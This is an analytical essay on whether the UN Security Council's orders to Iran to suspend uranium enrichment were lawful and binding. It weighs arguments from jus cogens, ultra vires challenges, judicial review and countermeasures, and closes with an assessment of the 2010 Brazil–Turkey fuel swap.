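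Coffey argues that the word "inalienable" made the peaceful part of the right non-negotiable. A dictionary she quotes defines it as "not subject to being taken away from or given away by the possessor". The drafters based Article IV on a clause in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. That clause protects peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't call the right inalienable, and Coffey infers that the drafters added the word to reassure states that were giving up the option of a bomb.

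This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a suspension, because a state that pauses an activity keeps the right to it, as Iran had insisted in 2003 and 2004. But the Council set no end date, which made the suspension harder to distinguish from a permanent ban.

Coffey is probably right that Article 103 does not displace general international law. But a treaty duty can restrict a customary freedom, so Article 25 would still bind Iran unless the right to enrich were one that no treaty could limit.

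### Joyner's argument that the order is void

Joyner claims on Arms Control Law that the right to peaceful nuclear energy, including enrichment, is one of the fundamental rights of states. He sees strong evidence for this in the more than 190 states that have joined the NPT and so recognised an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy.

In his view, a state's rights oblige other states and international organisations not to act "in serious prejudice" of them. Where the right is fundamental, that duty is jus cogens, one of the few rules that no treaty can override. The duty binds the Council because it is an organ of an international organisation. He concludes that the Council violated international law by ordering Iran to stop enriching, and that the order is "void of legal effect".

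Joyner thinks Article 103 cannot make the order prevail over the treaty right because it "just doesn't really apply at all to this case". The article ranks UN members' obligations against one another. It does not mention the Council's obligations or cover conflicts between obligations and rights.

Joyner is right about the wording, but Article 103 only reinforces Iran's duty to obey under Article 25. To free Iran from that duty, he has to show that the order is void. That requires showing both that enrichment is a fundamental right and that the duty to respect it outranks the Charter.

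His evidence for a fundamental right is weak. The NPT's many parties show broad agreement on its text, but that text attaches conditions to the right. The idea that states have fundamental rights is old. Coffey cites the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which says that such rights cannot be affected in any way, but she concedes that it does not list them. Ford, whom Coffey quotes, accepts that the right predates the NPT but thinks it may come from nothing "more profound" than a sovereign state's freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid.

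Joyner's use of the Lotus principle makes that reply hard to answer. The principle permits a state to enrich uranium only until a rule forbids it. According to the 1927 Lotus judgment, the rules that bind states come from their own free will "as expressed in conventions" or in accepted usage. The Charter is a convention, and a Security Council decision under Article 25 supplies the prohibition. The Lotus principle is therefore not enough to support Joyner's conclusion, and he has to rely on the much bolder claim that the right is fundamental.

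If breaching the duty not to cause serious prejudice made a Council decision void, few sanctions would be valid. Article 41 lets the Council interrupt a state's trade, transport and communications, and it is difficult to do any of these without seriously prejudicing the state's sovereign rights. Joyner could reply that the duty protects only fundamental rights, but he would then need a way to distinguish them from ordinary ones, and the label "inalienable" is not enough to do that.

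A reader named Marianne raised another objection in the comments on his post. She suggested that a state that had run a weapons programme and built a fuel plant in secret might fail Article IV's condition of peaceful purposes, even if no one had found a breach of Articles I or II. Other readers answered that Iran had corrected its safeguards breaches and that the NPT does not provide for taking technology away as a punishment.

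If Marianne is correct, Iran had no treaty right for the Council to violate. But the Council never found that Iran had forfeited any right, and a defender of the order does not need to prove that it had, because Article 25 can require a state to suspend even a lawful activity.

### The limit set by jus cogens

Joyner is more convincing when he says that some rules bind the Council. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a rule belongs to jus cogens if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no derogation from it is permitted. A treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void. The Charter is also a treaty, so it is hard to see how states could have used it to empower the Council to order genocide.

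In a 1993 opinion in Bosnia's genocide case, Judge Lauterpacht wrote that the priority in Article 103 does not extend to a conflict between a Council resolution and jus cogens. The National Interest's *Iran Has a Right to Enrich* quotes this passage in support of Iran. Lord Bingham made the same exception in the House of Lords. A Council order to commit torture would therefore not be binding, despite Articles 25 and 103.

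Few lawyers would put enrichment in this class. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject, published a list of examples that includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, torture and apartheid, and the right of self-determination. The list is not exhaustive, but nothing on it resembles a right to a particular technology.

Iran's best argument is self-determination. Coffey links the word "inalienable" to a state's freedom to make its own economic decisions, and a government could argue that this includes its choice of energy supply. But the argument would also apply to nearly every sanction, since nearly every sanction interferes with some economic choice, and the Charter expressly allows the Council to impose sanctions.

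The National Interest argues instead that the sovereign equality of states is jus cogens, so the Council could suspend enrichment in Iran only if it did so in every other member state. But the Council's job under Chapter VII is to deal with particular threats, and it can rarely do that by treating all states alike. The Charter also gives five members a veto, so it cannot require equality in everything the Council does.

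State practice is the main reason to doubt that the right to enrich uranium is a rule from which no derogation is permitted. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich, and Iran accepted limits on its own enrichment in 2015. If the right were such a rule, those commitments would be void, and neither government has treated them as void.

Joyner might reply that a state may limit its own right, though others may not take it away. He could then explain the Emirati promise and keep his conclusion. But his argument would then depend on consent, and Iran consented to Article 25 when it joined the United Nations. Iran has a better argument in that article's final words, because an order that was not "in accordance with the present Charter" would not bind Iran, whatever the rank of the right to enrich.

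## Judging Iran's claim that the Council exceeded its powers

Iran has maintained since 2006 that the Council's orders were ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. If Iran is right, the orders created no duty under Article 25, however clearly the Council worded them.

Iranian officials developed the argument in 2008. On 3 March, the day the Council adopted Resolution 1803, Iran's UN ambassador, Khazaee (2008), in *The peaceful nuclear program of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, gave the Council eight reasons for refusing to suspend enrichment. Foreign Minister Manouchehr Mottaki then sent the UN Secretary-General a 20-page letter dated 24 March. According to the Associated Press, he wrote that the Council had exceeded its powers and acted inconsistently with the Charter. The Government of Iran referred to Mottaki's letter for its position when it replied to a 1 August letter from France,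 the United Kingdom and the United States.

Iran later made a longer legal argument, in June 2012, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 14 December 2012 received from the Permanent Mission* (2012), usually cited by lawyers as INFCIRC/847. Coffey calls the argument detailed and well reasoned, and complains that nobody engaged with the legal issues. Several of Iran's points are sound, but some of the soundest count against the IAEA rather than the Council.

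### The limits in Article 24

Article 24 of the UN Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's Purposes and Principles, and Iran concludes that an order that conflicts with them is not binding. Few lawyers would dispute that the Council must obey the law, and Iran quotes a ruling of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal that the Charter does not conceive of the Council as "unbound by law". It is harder to identify a purpose or principle that the order to suspend enrichment violated.

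Iran relies mainly on Article 1(1), from which it quotes the words "peaceful means, and in conformity with the principles of justice and international law". In the Charter, those words describe how the UN should settle disputes. Iran does not quote an earlier part of the same paragraph, which tells the UN to take "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace, without that condition. Iran could answer that the Council presented the suspension as a step towards a negotiated solution, and that the suspension was therefore part of a settlement. But the Council ordered only the suspension and did not impose the terms of any settlement.

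Iran also cites the preamble's hope for "better standards of life" and the purpose of economic and social cooperation in Article 1(3). The preamble does not help it much, because "Purposes and Principles" is the title of the Charter's first chapter, which consists of Articles 1 and 2. Almost any sanction reduces cooperation, yet Article 41 expressly permits sanctions. Iran also argues that the resolutions gave effect to threats to attack its nuclear sites, contrary to Article 2(4). Some governments did make such threats, but the Council named Article 41 to avoid authorizing force.

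Iran has a better point about interference in its internal affairs. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Council based Resolution 1696 on Article 40, which covers provisional measures. In 1995 the Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges remarked that such measures are not enforcement action, so the bar applies to them. The judges added that lawyers strongly disagree about whether provisional measures bind states.

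The reply is that Iran's nuclear programme stopped being a purely domestic matter when Iran joined the NPT and accepted inspections. From December 2006 the Council also acted under Article 41, and the ban on intervening in domestic matters has an exception for enforcement measures. So even if Iran's argument succeeded, the order would be invalid for less than five months. Iran also argues that the Council never determined that there was a threat to the peace. The Council did not say so explicitly, but it probably implied it.

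### Obedience only to lawful decisions

Khazaee called the order a "gross violation of Article 25". Taken literally, this is odd, because Article 25 imposes a duty on members, not on the Council. His point was about the article's closing words, "in accordance with the present Charter", which could describe either how members must carry out the Council's decisions or which decisions they must carry out. Iran reads them the second way, so that members must carry out only decisions that comply with the Charter.

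In a footnote to the 2012 note, Iran cites the Namibia opinion of 1971 as holding that members must comply "only if" a decision accords with the Charter. Iran added the word "only", but the paraphrase is fair. The International Court of Justice first found that the Council's decisions on Namibia conformed to the Purposes and Principles, and then concluded that they were "consequently" binding. The Court would have had little reason to establish conformity first if unlawful decisions were binding too.

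Iran is therefore right on the general point, but this helps it little without separate proof that the order was unlawful. Khazaee tried to supply that proof by alleging bad faith, saying that the states insisting on suspension had meant to prolong it and eventually make it permanent. The European offer of 2005 supports his account of those governments' aims, but it does not show that the Council shared them. Russia and China had taken no part in that offer, and both voted for the sanctions.

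Khazaee also argued that the order had lost its justification by 2008. Under the work plan of August 2007, Iran had answered the IAEA's list of questions in less than six months, although this was expected to take at least 18. ElBaradei had announced that all the outstanding issues were clear. The alleged weapons studies were still open, but Iran said that they had never been on the list. It had agreed only to give its assessment of them once it had received the documents, and the agency had confirmed in the plan that no other issues remained.

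The agency showed Iran some of the material but could not hand over the originals. Iran still submitted a 117-page assessment, in which it called the allegations fabricated. In 2009 ElBaradei urged the governments that had supplied the documents to let him share more, because the restriction was making it hard for the agency to make progress.

This is a persuasive complaint against the IAEA, since a state can hardly respond fully to documents it may not examine. But the Council was not a party to the work plan and did not have to lift its order when Iran completed the listed steps. The remaining question, whether Iran had worked on a weapon, also mattered more to international peace than most of the questions the agency had closed.

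### The referral from Vienna

Iran argues that its case reached the Council unlawfully because it had not breached its safeguards agreement. Khazaee said that Iran did not accept a rule requiring early notice of new facilities until 2003. Before then, it had to inform the IAEA 180 days before putting nuclear material into a plant. Iran told the agency about the Esfahan conversion plant in 2000, four years before it began operating.

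That is a good answer to the charge that Iran concealed Esfahan, but it does not address the uranium Iran imported in 1991 without reporting it, or the centrifuge tests at Kalaye Electric. Both breached the reporting duties Iran had accepted in 1974, regardless of the rules on new buildings.

The 2012 note, which the IAEA circulated at Iran's request, contains a more technical argument. Article 19 of the safeguards agreement allows the Board to report to the Council if it finds that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Board never made this finding and relied on Article XII.C of the Statute instead. Iran says the Board could not have made it, because every report by the director general confirmed that Iran had not diverted any declared material.

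But Article 19 refers to all material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that a state should have declared but did not. In February 2006 ElBaradei could not conclude that Iran had no such material. The Board could therefore probably have made the finding and avoided this objection. Iran also claims that a referral is possible *only* on that basis, but the words it quotes from Article 19 contain no such limit.

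Another difficulty is that Iran equates non-compliance with diversion. On that view, the Board could not report a state that had broken its reporting duties for years unless inspectors could show that it had diverted material. Iran also objects that the agency's reports never used the term "non-compliance". But the reports described failures and breaches, and it was the Board's job to decide whether these amounted to non-compliance.

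Even a defective referral by the IAEA Board would not invalidate the resolutions. Under Article 34 of the Charter, the Council may investigate any situation that might endanger peace, and under Article 35 any UN member may bring one to its attention. Iran insists that the IAEA and the UN are "entirely separate". If they are, a procedural mistake by the Board cannot remove the Council's powers under the Charter. Such a mistake would weaken the reasoning of Resolution 1696, in which the Council set out to make mandatory a suspension "required by the IAEA", but the Council could have ordered the suspension without mentioning the agency.

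### Changing the safeguards agreement

Iran says that nothing in its safeguards agreement or in the IAEA's Statute lets the Council take over the agency's role, impose new requirements or modify the parties' obligations. If Iran broke the agreement, the agency could end its assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment and, if the violations continued, expel Iran. Iran argues that only the agency and an arbitration panel under Article 22 can interpret or enforce the agreement.

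Iran is right that the Council cannot amend a treaty between two other parties. But the Council did not need to, because it could impose a separate duty under the Charter. Refusing to suspend enrichment would breach that duty but would not settle whether Iran had complied with its safeguards agreement. This explanation fits a 2008 IAEA report that Iran itself quotes, which describes the steps the Board wanted as going "beyond the formal requirements" of the safeguards agreement and the additional protocol.

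Separating Iran's duties under the Council's resolutions from those under its safeguards agreement sometimes favours Iran. In May 2012 the IAEA's director general urged Iran to carry out its "obligations", including the additional protocol, as required by "binding resolutions of the Board of Governors". The Board had no power to issue binding resolutions of that kind, and Iran had never ratified the protocol. An inspector who needs a Council resolution to justify a request should cite the resolution, without suggesting that the state has also broken its safeguards agreement.

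Iran took the argument too far over heavy water. The agency had asked to visit Iran's production plant and to sample heavy water stored at Esfahan. Iran answered, correctly, that its safeguards agreement did not cover heavy-water plants. It added that the Council had asked only for verification of a suspension, and that checking was "ridiculous" when Iran openly said it had not suspended the work. But in Resolution 1737 the Council had also ordered Iran to give the access needed to resolve the outstanding issues, and Iran's admission that it had breached the demand to suspend did not excuse it from giving that access.

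The IAEA also did not need Iran's permission to work for the Council. Iran cites the agency's relationship agreement with the UN for its rules on reporting non-compliance, and in the same agreement the IAEA agrees to give the Council information and assistance on request.

### Unequal treatment

Iran claims that the resolutions violated the sovereign equality of states, a principle in Article 2(1). It compares its treatment with that of other states, including those that had comprehensive safeguards but no additional protocol in force. In 2011 there were 61 states in that position, counting Iran, and the IAEA formally concluded that the declared material in all of them had remained in peaceful use. Iran asked why the agency paid such "extraordinary and discriminatory" attention to the protocol in its case. The obvious answer is Iran's record of undeclared work, which most of the other states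 did not share.

The comparison with states outside the NPT is more troubling. Iran said that it would have had more rights and fewer obligations if, like some others in the region, it had never joined the treaty. The Council's record partly supports this complaint. In 1981 the Council called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and in 1998 it called on India and Pakistan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. It did not enforce either call with sanctions, but it imposed four rounds of them on Iran, which had no nuclear weapon.

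Iran's complaint that the Council has not acted against Israel is weak in law, though it may be the most persuasive part of Iran's case politically. That inaction does not release Iran from an order addressed to it. Unequal treatment would matter legally if it showed that the Council's stated reasons were a pretext, but the IAEA had documented Iran's concealment before the Council acted.

### Compensation

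Christian Today's *Iran threatens legal action over U.N. sanctions* reports that Mottaki threatened legal action against Western states to recover losses that Iran attributed to the sanctions. This claim depends entirely on Iran's other claims. An organisation or state that breaks international law must normally repair the damage, but Iran could not claim compensation for sanctions that the Council had imposed lawfully.

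Iran would also have had trouble finding a court to hear its claim. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so Iran could not sue the UN there. It could sue a government that had voted for the sanctions only if that government had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. One possible route was the 1955 treaty of amity between Iran and the United States, which allowed either country to bring disputes about the treaty to the Court. However, the treaty made an exception for measures necessary to fulfil a party's obligations to maintain international peace and security. Iran sued under the treaty in 2018 over sanctions that the United States had reimposed on its own authority, but it never used the treaty to challenge the Council's sanctions.

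A claim against individual governments would also have been difficult, because Article 25 required members to apply the binding sanctions, and a state that obeys an order with no obvious legal defect has a good defence. Iran would have had to show that the sponsors became responsible for the order itself by proposing it and voting for it.

### Who decides whether the Council went too far

The Charter gives no court the task of reviewing Council decisions. The leading statement on this gap is in the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). Several governments had refused to help pay for UN operations in the Middle East and the Congo, and in December 1961 the General Assembly asked the Court whether the costs counted as UN expenses. The Court answered yes by nine votes to five, according to the opinion's summary.

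The International Court of Justice (1962) noted that the Charter's drafters had not accepted proposals to make the Court the Charter's final interpreter. Each UN organ must therefore determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least". UN action is presumed not to exceed the organization's powers when it can reasonably be called appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes.

Iran therefore had to prove that the order was unlawful. The order easily meets the condition for the presumption, since preventing the spread of nuclear weapons serves international peace. But evidence can rebut the presumption, and the words "in the first place at least" suggest that another body might review the question later, though the Court did not name one. Judge Percy Spender warned in a separate opinion that majority rule within the UN may in practice let its organs act beyond their powers.

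The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia partly overcame this problem. Its first defendant, Dusko Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. The trial judges refused to examine this argument. The appeal judges reasoned that every court must be able to determine whether it has jurisdiction, so they could examine the Council's decision for that limited purpose. They upheld it as a measure under Article 41. The tribunal's *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995) reports that all five judges agreed on the result.

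Iran quotes the ruling to show that the law binds the Council, but does not mention that the judges ruled in the Council's favour. They thought the Council had very wide discretion, which left little room for review except where there might be a "manifest contradiction" with the Purposes and Principles. They also refused to judge a measure's legality by whether it had worked. Under this standard, the Council could almost certainly order a state to suspend an activity with both civilian and military uses if the state had hidden part of it.

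The tribunal could consider the question only because its own existence depended on the answer. Another court would need a case whose outcome depended on the enrichment order. The Lockerbie litigation might have produced a ruling on the Council's powers, but it ended without one.

### Wins over sanctions lists

European judges have been bolder in protecting people and companies. After a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, the European Community froze his assets in Europe through its own regulation. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it affected him, finding that it infringed his fundamental rights, according to the court's *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008).

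The European Commission had suggested that a resolution that breached human rights might be ultra vires, but argued that a court outside the UN could say so only in a flagrant case. In *Joined Cases C-402/05 P and C-415/05 P* (2008), the European Court of Justice avoided that question. It reviewed the European regulation but held that it had no power to review the resolution behind it, even for conformity with jus cogens. It added that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law.

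The method works where a government or regional body has to turn a Council decision into local law. The European Court of Justice pointed out that the Charter lets members choose how to do this, which leaves room for their own legal safeguards. But the suspension order was addressed to Iran and needed no European law to take effect, so an EU court could unfreeze an Iranian company's money without affecting Iran's duty to suspend enrichment.

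That is roughly what happened with Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest banks. In January 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the freeze on its assets because the EU had not given adequate reasons and evidence for the listing. In June the United Kingdom's Supreme Court quashed a British order that had shut the bank out of London's financial market. Most of the judges found it arbitrary to single out one bank when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk, and unfair that the Treasury had not let Bank Mellat make its case before acting.

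Iran had similarly complained that it was singled out arbitrarily. Bank Mellat's complaint succeeded because British law allows a court to demand reasons for singling it out. Neither judgment concerned the enrichment order or a UN listing of Bank Mellat. The Council had listed a subsidiary of the bank in Resolution 1929, but the EU and the United Kingdom had chosen to act against the bank itself.

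### Disobedience as a legal remedy

Antonios Tzanakopoulos, a scholar of international law, argues in *Disobeying the Security Council* (2011) that a state can sometimes lawfully refuse to obey a Council order even if no court can review it. His theory applies the ordinary law of countermeasures to the UN. A countermeasure breaches an obligation, but the law excuses it because it responds to another party's earlier breach and aims to end that breach.

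The argument starts from the premise that the UN is responsible when the Council violates the Charter or general international law. Members usually have no court to turn to, so they have to judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred. If they find one, they may withhold the obedience they would otherwise owe under Article 25 until the Council complies with the law. They must first ask it to comply, and their response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

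The sanctions on Libya provide a partial precedent. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying them from September unless the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to try the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. In August the two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands. The threat may not have been the only reason they did so, but it shows how many states might check the Council by disobeying it together, after making a specific demand and allowing time to meet it.

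Iran's refusal looked different, partly because Iran was the target of the order and acted alone. It met one of the conditions by protesting repeatedly and asking the Council to withdraw the order. But Iran claimed a right to continue enriching in any case, so it did not present its enrichment as a temporary response that would end once the Council acted lawfully. The refusal was also hard to reverse, because even if Iran later switched off its centrifuges, its engineers would keep what they had learned from running them.

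The draft articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2011, also count against the theory. Under Article 52, members may not use countermeasures against an organisation for breaking its own rules unless those rules allow it. Most of Iran's complaints were about breaches of the Charter, which contains no such permission. The draft articles are not a treaty, so a supporter of the theory can reject this limit, but it suggests that the Commission wanted to protect organisations from members choosing which decisions to obey.

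The usual objection to this theory is that each state would judge its own case. Any government under sanctions could declare them unlawful, and those that most deserved them would have the strongest reason to do so. A defender of the theory can reply that the Council also judges its own case, and that disobedience is risky because a state that misjudges the law is responsible for its breach. For Iran that risk was small, since no court could rule on the breach and the Council had already imposed the sanctions. The theory is more convincing for third states that have to enforce an order and have less to gain from finding it illegal.

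Iran could have sought an outside opinion through the General Assembly, which can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question under Article 96 of the Charter. The permanent members have no veto in the Assembly. Khazaee claimed the support of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose 118 members made up well over half of the Assembly. In September 2006 their leaders had stressed the difference between legal safeguards obligations and voluntary steps to build confidence. But the Assembly never asked for an opinion on the resolutions. Governments could agree that Iran's earlier suspension had been voluntary and still accept that the Council could order a new one. In March 2007 Indonesia, Qatar and South Africa, all members of the movement, voted for Resolution 1747.

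## Responding to a mediated offer: the 2010 Brazil–Turkey fuel swap

In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey, both elected members of the Security Council, persuaded Iran to agree to send part of its enriched uranium abroad. The agreement did not require Iran to stop enriching or to accept that the Council's orders were lawful. Twenty-three days after it was reached, the Council imposed new sanctions, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

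### A reactor short of fuel

The deal concerned the Tehran Research Reactor, a US-supplied reactor that produces medical isotopes. It needs fuel enriched to about 20%, and its supply was due to run out in 2010. Crail writes in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* that only Argentina and France could make such fuel. Iran asked the IAEA for help obtaining the fuel on 2 June 2009, according to the Arms Control Association.

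Iran had a growing stock of uranium enriched to about 3.5%, so foreign suppliers could provide the fuel and take some of that stock in exchange. The exchange was attractive because, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, the amount of Iranian uranium equivalent to about 20 years of reactor fuel happened to be almost exactly what Iran would need as feed for one bomb.

President Obama had also changed U.S. policy by committing the country to participate fully in talks with Iran without preconditions, according to *The Deal That Got Away*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center. In October 2009, after a meeting in Vienna, ElBaradei drafted an agreement under which Iran would ship 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia in a single batch by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further, and France would turn it into fuel.

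The United States, Russia and France, which together with the IAEA formed the "Vienna Group", accepted the draft. The IAEA (2009) reported that Iran said it was considering the proposal favourably but needed a few more days. Leading politicians in Tehran then opposed it. Iran demanded "100 percent guarantees" that the fuel would arrive, and suggested either a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil or a series of small batches. Both ideas would have protected Iran from a supplier that took the uranium and delivered nothing. They would also have kept much of the stock in Iran while the fuel was being made, which would have defeated the Vienna Group's purpose.

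ElBaradei proposed a compromise in which Turkey would hold the uranium until the fuel arrived, but Iran did not accept it that winter. On 9 February 2010, Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself, although it could not yet make the fuel plates. That month, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran would stop if Western countries supplied the fuel.

### The two proposals compared

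The foreign ministers of Iran, Turkey and Brazil signed their agreement on 17 May. Like the 2003 statement with the Europeans, it is known as the Tehran Declaration. The table compares the text in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010) with the Vienna Group's earlier terms, as Crail and the group's later objections describe them.

| Term | Vienna Group's terms, late 2009 | Tehran Declaration, May 2010 |
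|---|---|---|
| Uranium leaving Iran | 1,200 kg | 1,200 kg |
| Destination | Russia, then France; later, storage in Turkey | Turkey |
| Control | IAEA custody | Iran keeps ownership; Iran and the IAEA may post observers |
| Date of shipment | By the end of 2009 | Within a month, under a further agreement that has no deadline |
| Fuel for Iran | First delivery within about a year, the rest later | All 120 kg within a year |
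| Return of the uranium | If the suppliers fail to deliver (storage version) | At Iran's request, if the Declaration's provisions "are not respected" |

Iran now agreed to part with the uranium before it received any fuel, which was a real concession, but it also gained a broad right to take the uranium back. In the fourth point of the Declaration, the ministers spoke of refraining from "measures, actions and rhetorical statements" that would jeopardize Iran's rights under the NPT. Iran could have argued that new sanctions broke that provision, and then asked Turkey to return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally".

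The ministers opened by recalling the right of all NPT parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, including "enrichment activities". The European and six-power texts of 2003 to 2008 had not included enrichment in that right. The ministers did not mention the Council's order to suspend enrichment, which was still in force. Iran had now persuaded two members of the Council to endorse its reading of Article IV despite that order.

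### Why the same 1,200 kg meant less

The ministers did not specify whether 1,200 kg meant uranium or uranium hexafluoride, the gas in which Iran stored it. The amount of fuel Iran was to receive fits hexafluoride. At 3.5% enrichment, 1,200 kg of hexafluoride contains about 811 kg of uranium. If the waste has the composition of natural uranium, enriching that uranium to 19.75% yields 811 × (0.035 − 0.00711) / (0.1975 − 0.00711) = 119 kg, almost exactly that amount.

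The IAEA's 2009 and 2010 reports, both titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, give Iran's output. The last row below assumes the same waste, so that Iran needs 32 kg of 3.5% uranium for each kilogram of 90% uranium.

| | 30 October 2009 | 1 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched hexafluoride produced since 2007 | 1,763 kg | 2,427 kg |
| Left in Iran after shipping 1,200 kg | 563 kg | 1,227 kg |
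| Share leaving Iran | 68% | 49% |
| 90% uranium that Iran could make from the remainder | About 12 kg | About 26 kg |

The 1,200 kg would yield about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, consistent with Crail's estimate that it was enough for one weapon. In October 2009 the swap would have left Iran with feed for roughly half a weapon, but by May 2010 it would have left enough for one. To leave 563 kg, as the swap would have done in October, Iran would have had to ship 1,864 kg.

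These figures slightly overstate the stock of reactor-grade uranium in May, because Iran had fed about 172 kg of it into the cascade enriching to 20%. But that uranium was still in Iran, and some of it was now closer to weapons grade.

Production had also sped up. Iran made 619 kg in the 160 days to 1 May, or 3.9 kg a day. At that rate, it could have replaced the whole shipment in about ten months, before the last of the fuel was due. At the average rate of the year before October 2009, it would have needed about fifteen months.

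### What Obama had asked for

Brazil had reason to think Washington would welcome the deal. On 20 April Obama wrote to President Lula that shipping 1,200 kg of uranium out of Iran would build confidence by "substantially reducing" Iran's stock. He urged Brazil to impress on Iran the opportunity to store the uranium in Turkey. Lula later released the full text of the letter, according to Prospect's *Are Obama's hands tied on Iran?* (2010).

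Britské listy's *Obama's Letter to Lula about Iran* (2010), relaying a São Paulo newspaper's report, claims that the deal followed Obama's requests point by point. That claim is fair for the quantity, the place of storage and the order of the exchange. An article on MR Online adds that Obama did not ask Iran to stop enriching, even to 20%. Iran had been enriching to that level for ten weeks when he wrote the letter.

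Obama's letter did mention the Council's order. According to The Daily Signal, which calls the letter ambiguous, Obama referred to Iran's "continuing defiance" of resolutions mandating that it "cease" enrichment, though the resolutions required Iran to suspend it. But he mentioned this defiance only to say that the United States had been ready to support a swap despite it. A senior American official said afterwards that the letter was not meant as a comprehensive position, because nobody had asked Brazil and Turkey to negotiate for the Vienna Group.

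The two governments also disagreed about what they had told each other in private. Celso Amorim, Brazil's foreign minister, said that nobody had told Brazil to forget the deal if Iran kept enriching to 20%. American officials replied that they had raised the subject, and that Brazil's UN ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, had asked Iran's foreign minister about it at a dinner on 7 May. Her question suggests that Brazil knew the issue mattered, but it does not show that Washington had made an end to 20% enrichment a condition.

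The objection that Iran's stock had grown is harder to defend. At the average rate, Iran had already produced about 2,380 kg by 20 April. Obama therefore described a reduction of about half as substantial, but a month later his spokesman and the British and French governments treated it as a weakness.

### The objections and the vote

Iran formally accepted the Declaration in a letter to the IAEA dated 24 May. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2010) shows that the agency was still waiting for the three governments' answers on 7 June. They answered on 9 June, the day the Council voted, and each attached an identical paper of "concerns" (IAEA, 2010). MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith* reproduces the paper's nine points from Reuters, with a hostile commentary by Tomás Rosa Bueno, a freelance translator.

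Several of the points were details that the planned follow-up agreement could have settled, such as what would happen to the uranium in Turkey after the fuel arrived. The three governments were largely wrong to complain that Iran had not indicated its willingness to meet the six powers. The ministers had welcomed Iran's readiness to do so, though without promising that the talks would focus on the nuclear programme.

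The complaint about delivery was more serious than it looks. The three governments were confident that nobody could supply all the fuel within a year, and a missed deadline would have given Iran an easy reason to recall its uranium. Rosa Bueno answered that countries with most of the world's enrichment capacity could surely meet the deadline, but this overlooks how hard it is to make the fuel plates.

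The three governments also objected that Iran was asserting a right to enrich although the Council's resolutions "prohibit" it from doing so. Rosa Bueno called this a lie, because the resolutions only demand a suspension. He is right about the wording, but a mandatory suspension barred Iran from enriching just as a temporary ban would have.

The most damaging objection to the swap was that Iran would keep enriching uranium to 20%. On the day of the Declaration, Salehi told Reuters that there was "no relation" between the swap and this work, which would continue. In February he had offered to stop in exchange for fuel, so he was withdrawing that offer just as Iran's partners tried to obtain the fuel. By the method used earlier for reactor-grade uranium, about 92% of the separative work needed for 90% uranium has been done by the time it reaches 19.75%, compared with 73% at 3.67%. The amounts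 were still small, as Iran had withdrawn only 5.7 kg of hexafluoride enriched to about 20% by early April. But fuel from abroad would have removed Iran's stated reason for making more.

Resolution 1929 passed by 12 votes to 2, with one abstention (UN Security Council, 2010). Russia had welcomed the Declaration in May, but it signed the objections and voted for the sanctions. Viotti said Brazil voted no to honour the Declaration and because it expected the sanctions to be ineffective, to hurt the Iranian people and to help those on all sides who did not want a peaceful solution (UN Department of Public Information, *Statements by National Governments Regarding the Adoption of UN Security Council Resolution*, 2010).

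Turkey's ambassador, Ertuğrul Apakan, also argued that sanctions would damage the momentum the Declaration had created. He added that the Vienna Group's negative reply, which had arrived only hours earlier, was decisive in Turkey's vote. Lebanon, which had spoken against new sanctions, abstained because its government had not reached a final position. Hezbollah, a party with links to Iran, held seats in the Lebanese parliament.

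### Weighing an offer that meets part of the demand

An American official defended the sanctions by pointing out that the swap had nothing to do with what the Council wanted, "a suspension of all enrichment". This is legally correct, since Iran would still have been in breach of the order after the shipment. But the same was true of the October proposal, which three permanent members had supported. They had already decided that a partial step could be worth having, so they needed to show that this one was no longer worth what they would have to give up for it.

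On the uranium alone, accepting the swap was probably better than refusing it. Iran would have gone on enriching to 20% either way, but the swap would have removed 1,200 kg of uranium from its stock, putting the stock back by about ten months. However, Iran had indicated that it would not go through with the exchange under new sanctions, so accepting the offer meant at least postponing a draft sanctions resolution that China and Russia had agreed to. If Iran had then stalled over the follow-up agreement, the sponsors might not have been able to win China's and Russia's votes again.

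Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, said that Iran had agreed to the swap only because the Council was about to publish the draft. If she was right, the threat of sanctions had produced a concession that months of talks had not, which was a reason to keep the draft ready while testing the offer. The sponsors also had time. Even before the Declaration, Western diplomats had said that progress would be hard while Lebanon held the Council's presidency in May. The Vienna Group could have used the last two weeks of May to ask Iran in writing to stop enriching to 20% and to ship a larger amount by a fixed date. A refusal would have strengthened the case for sanctions and made Brazil's and Turkey's votes harder to explain.

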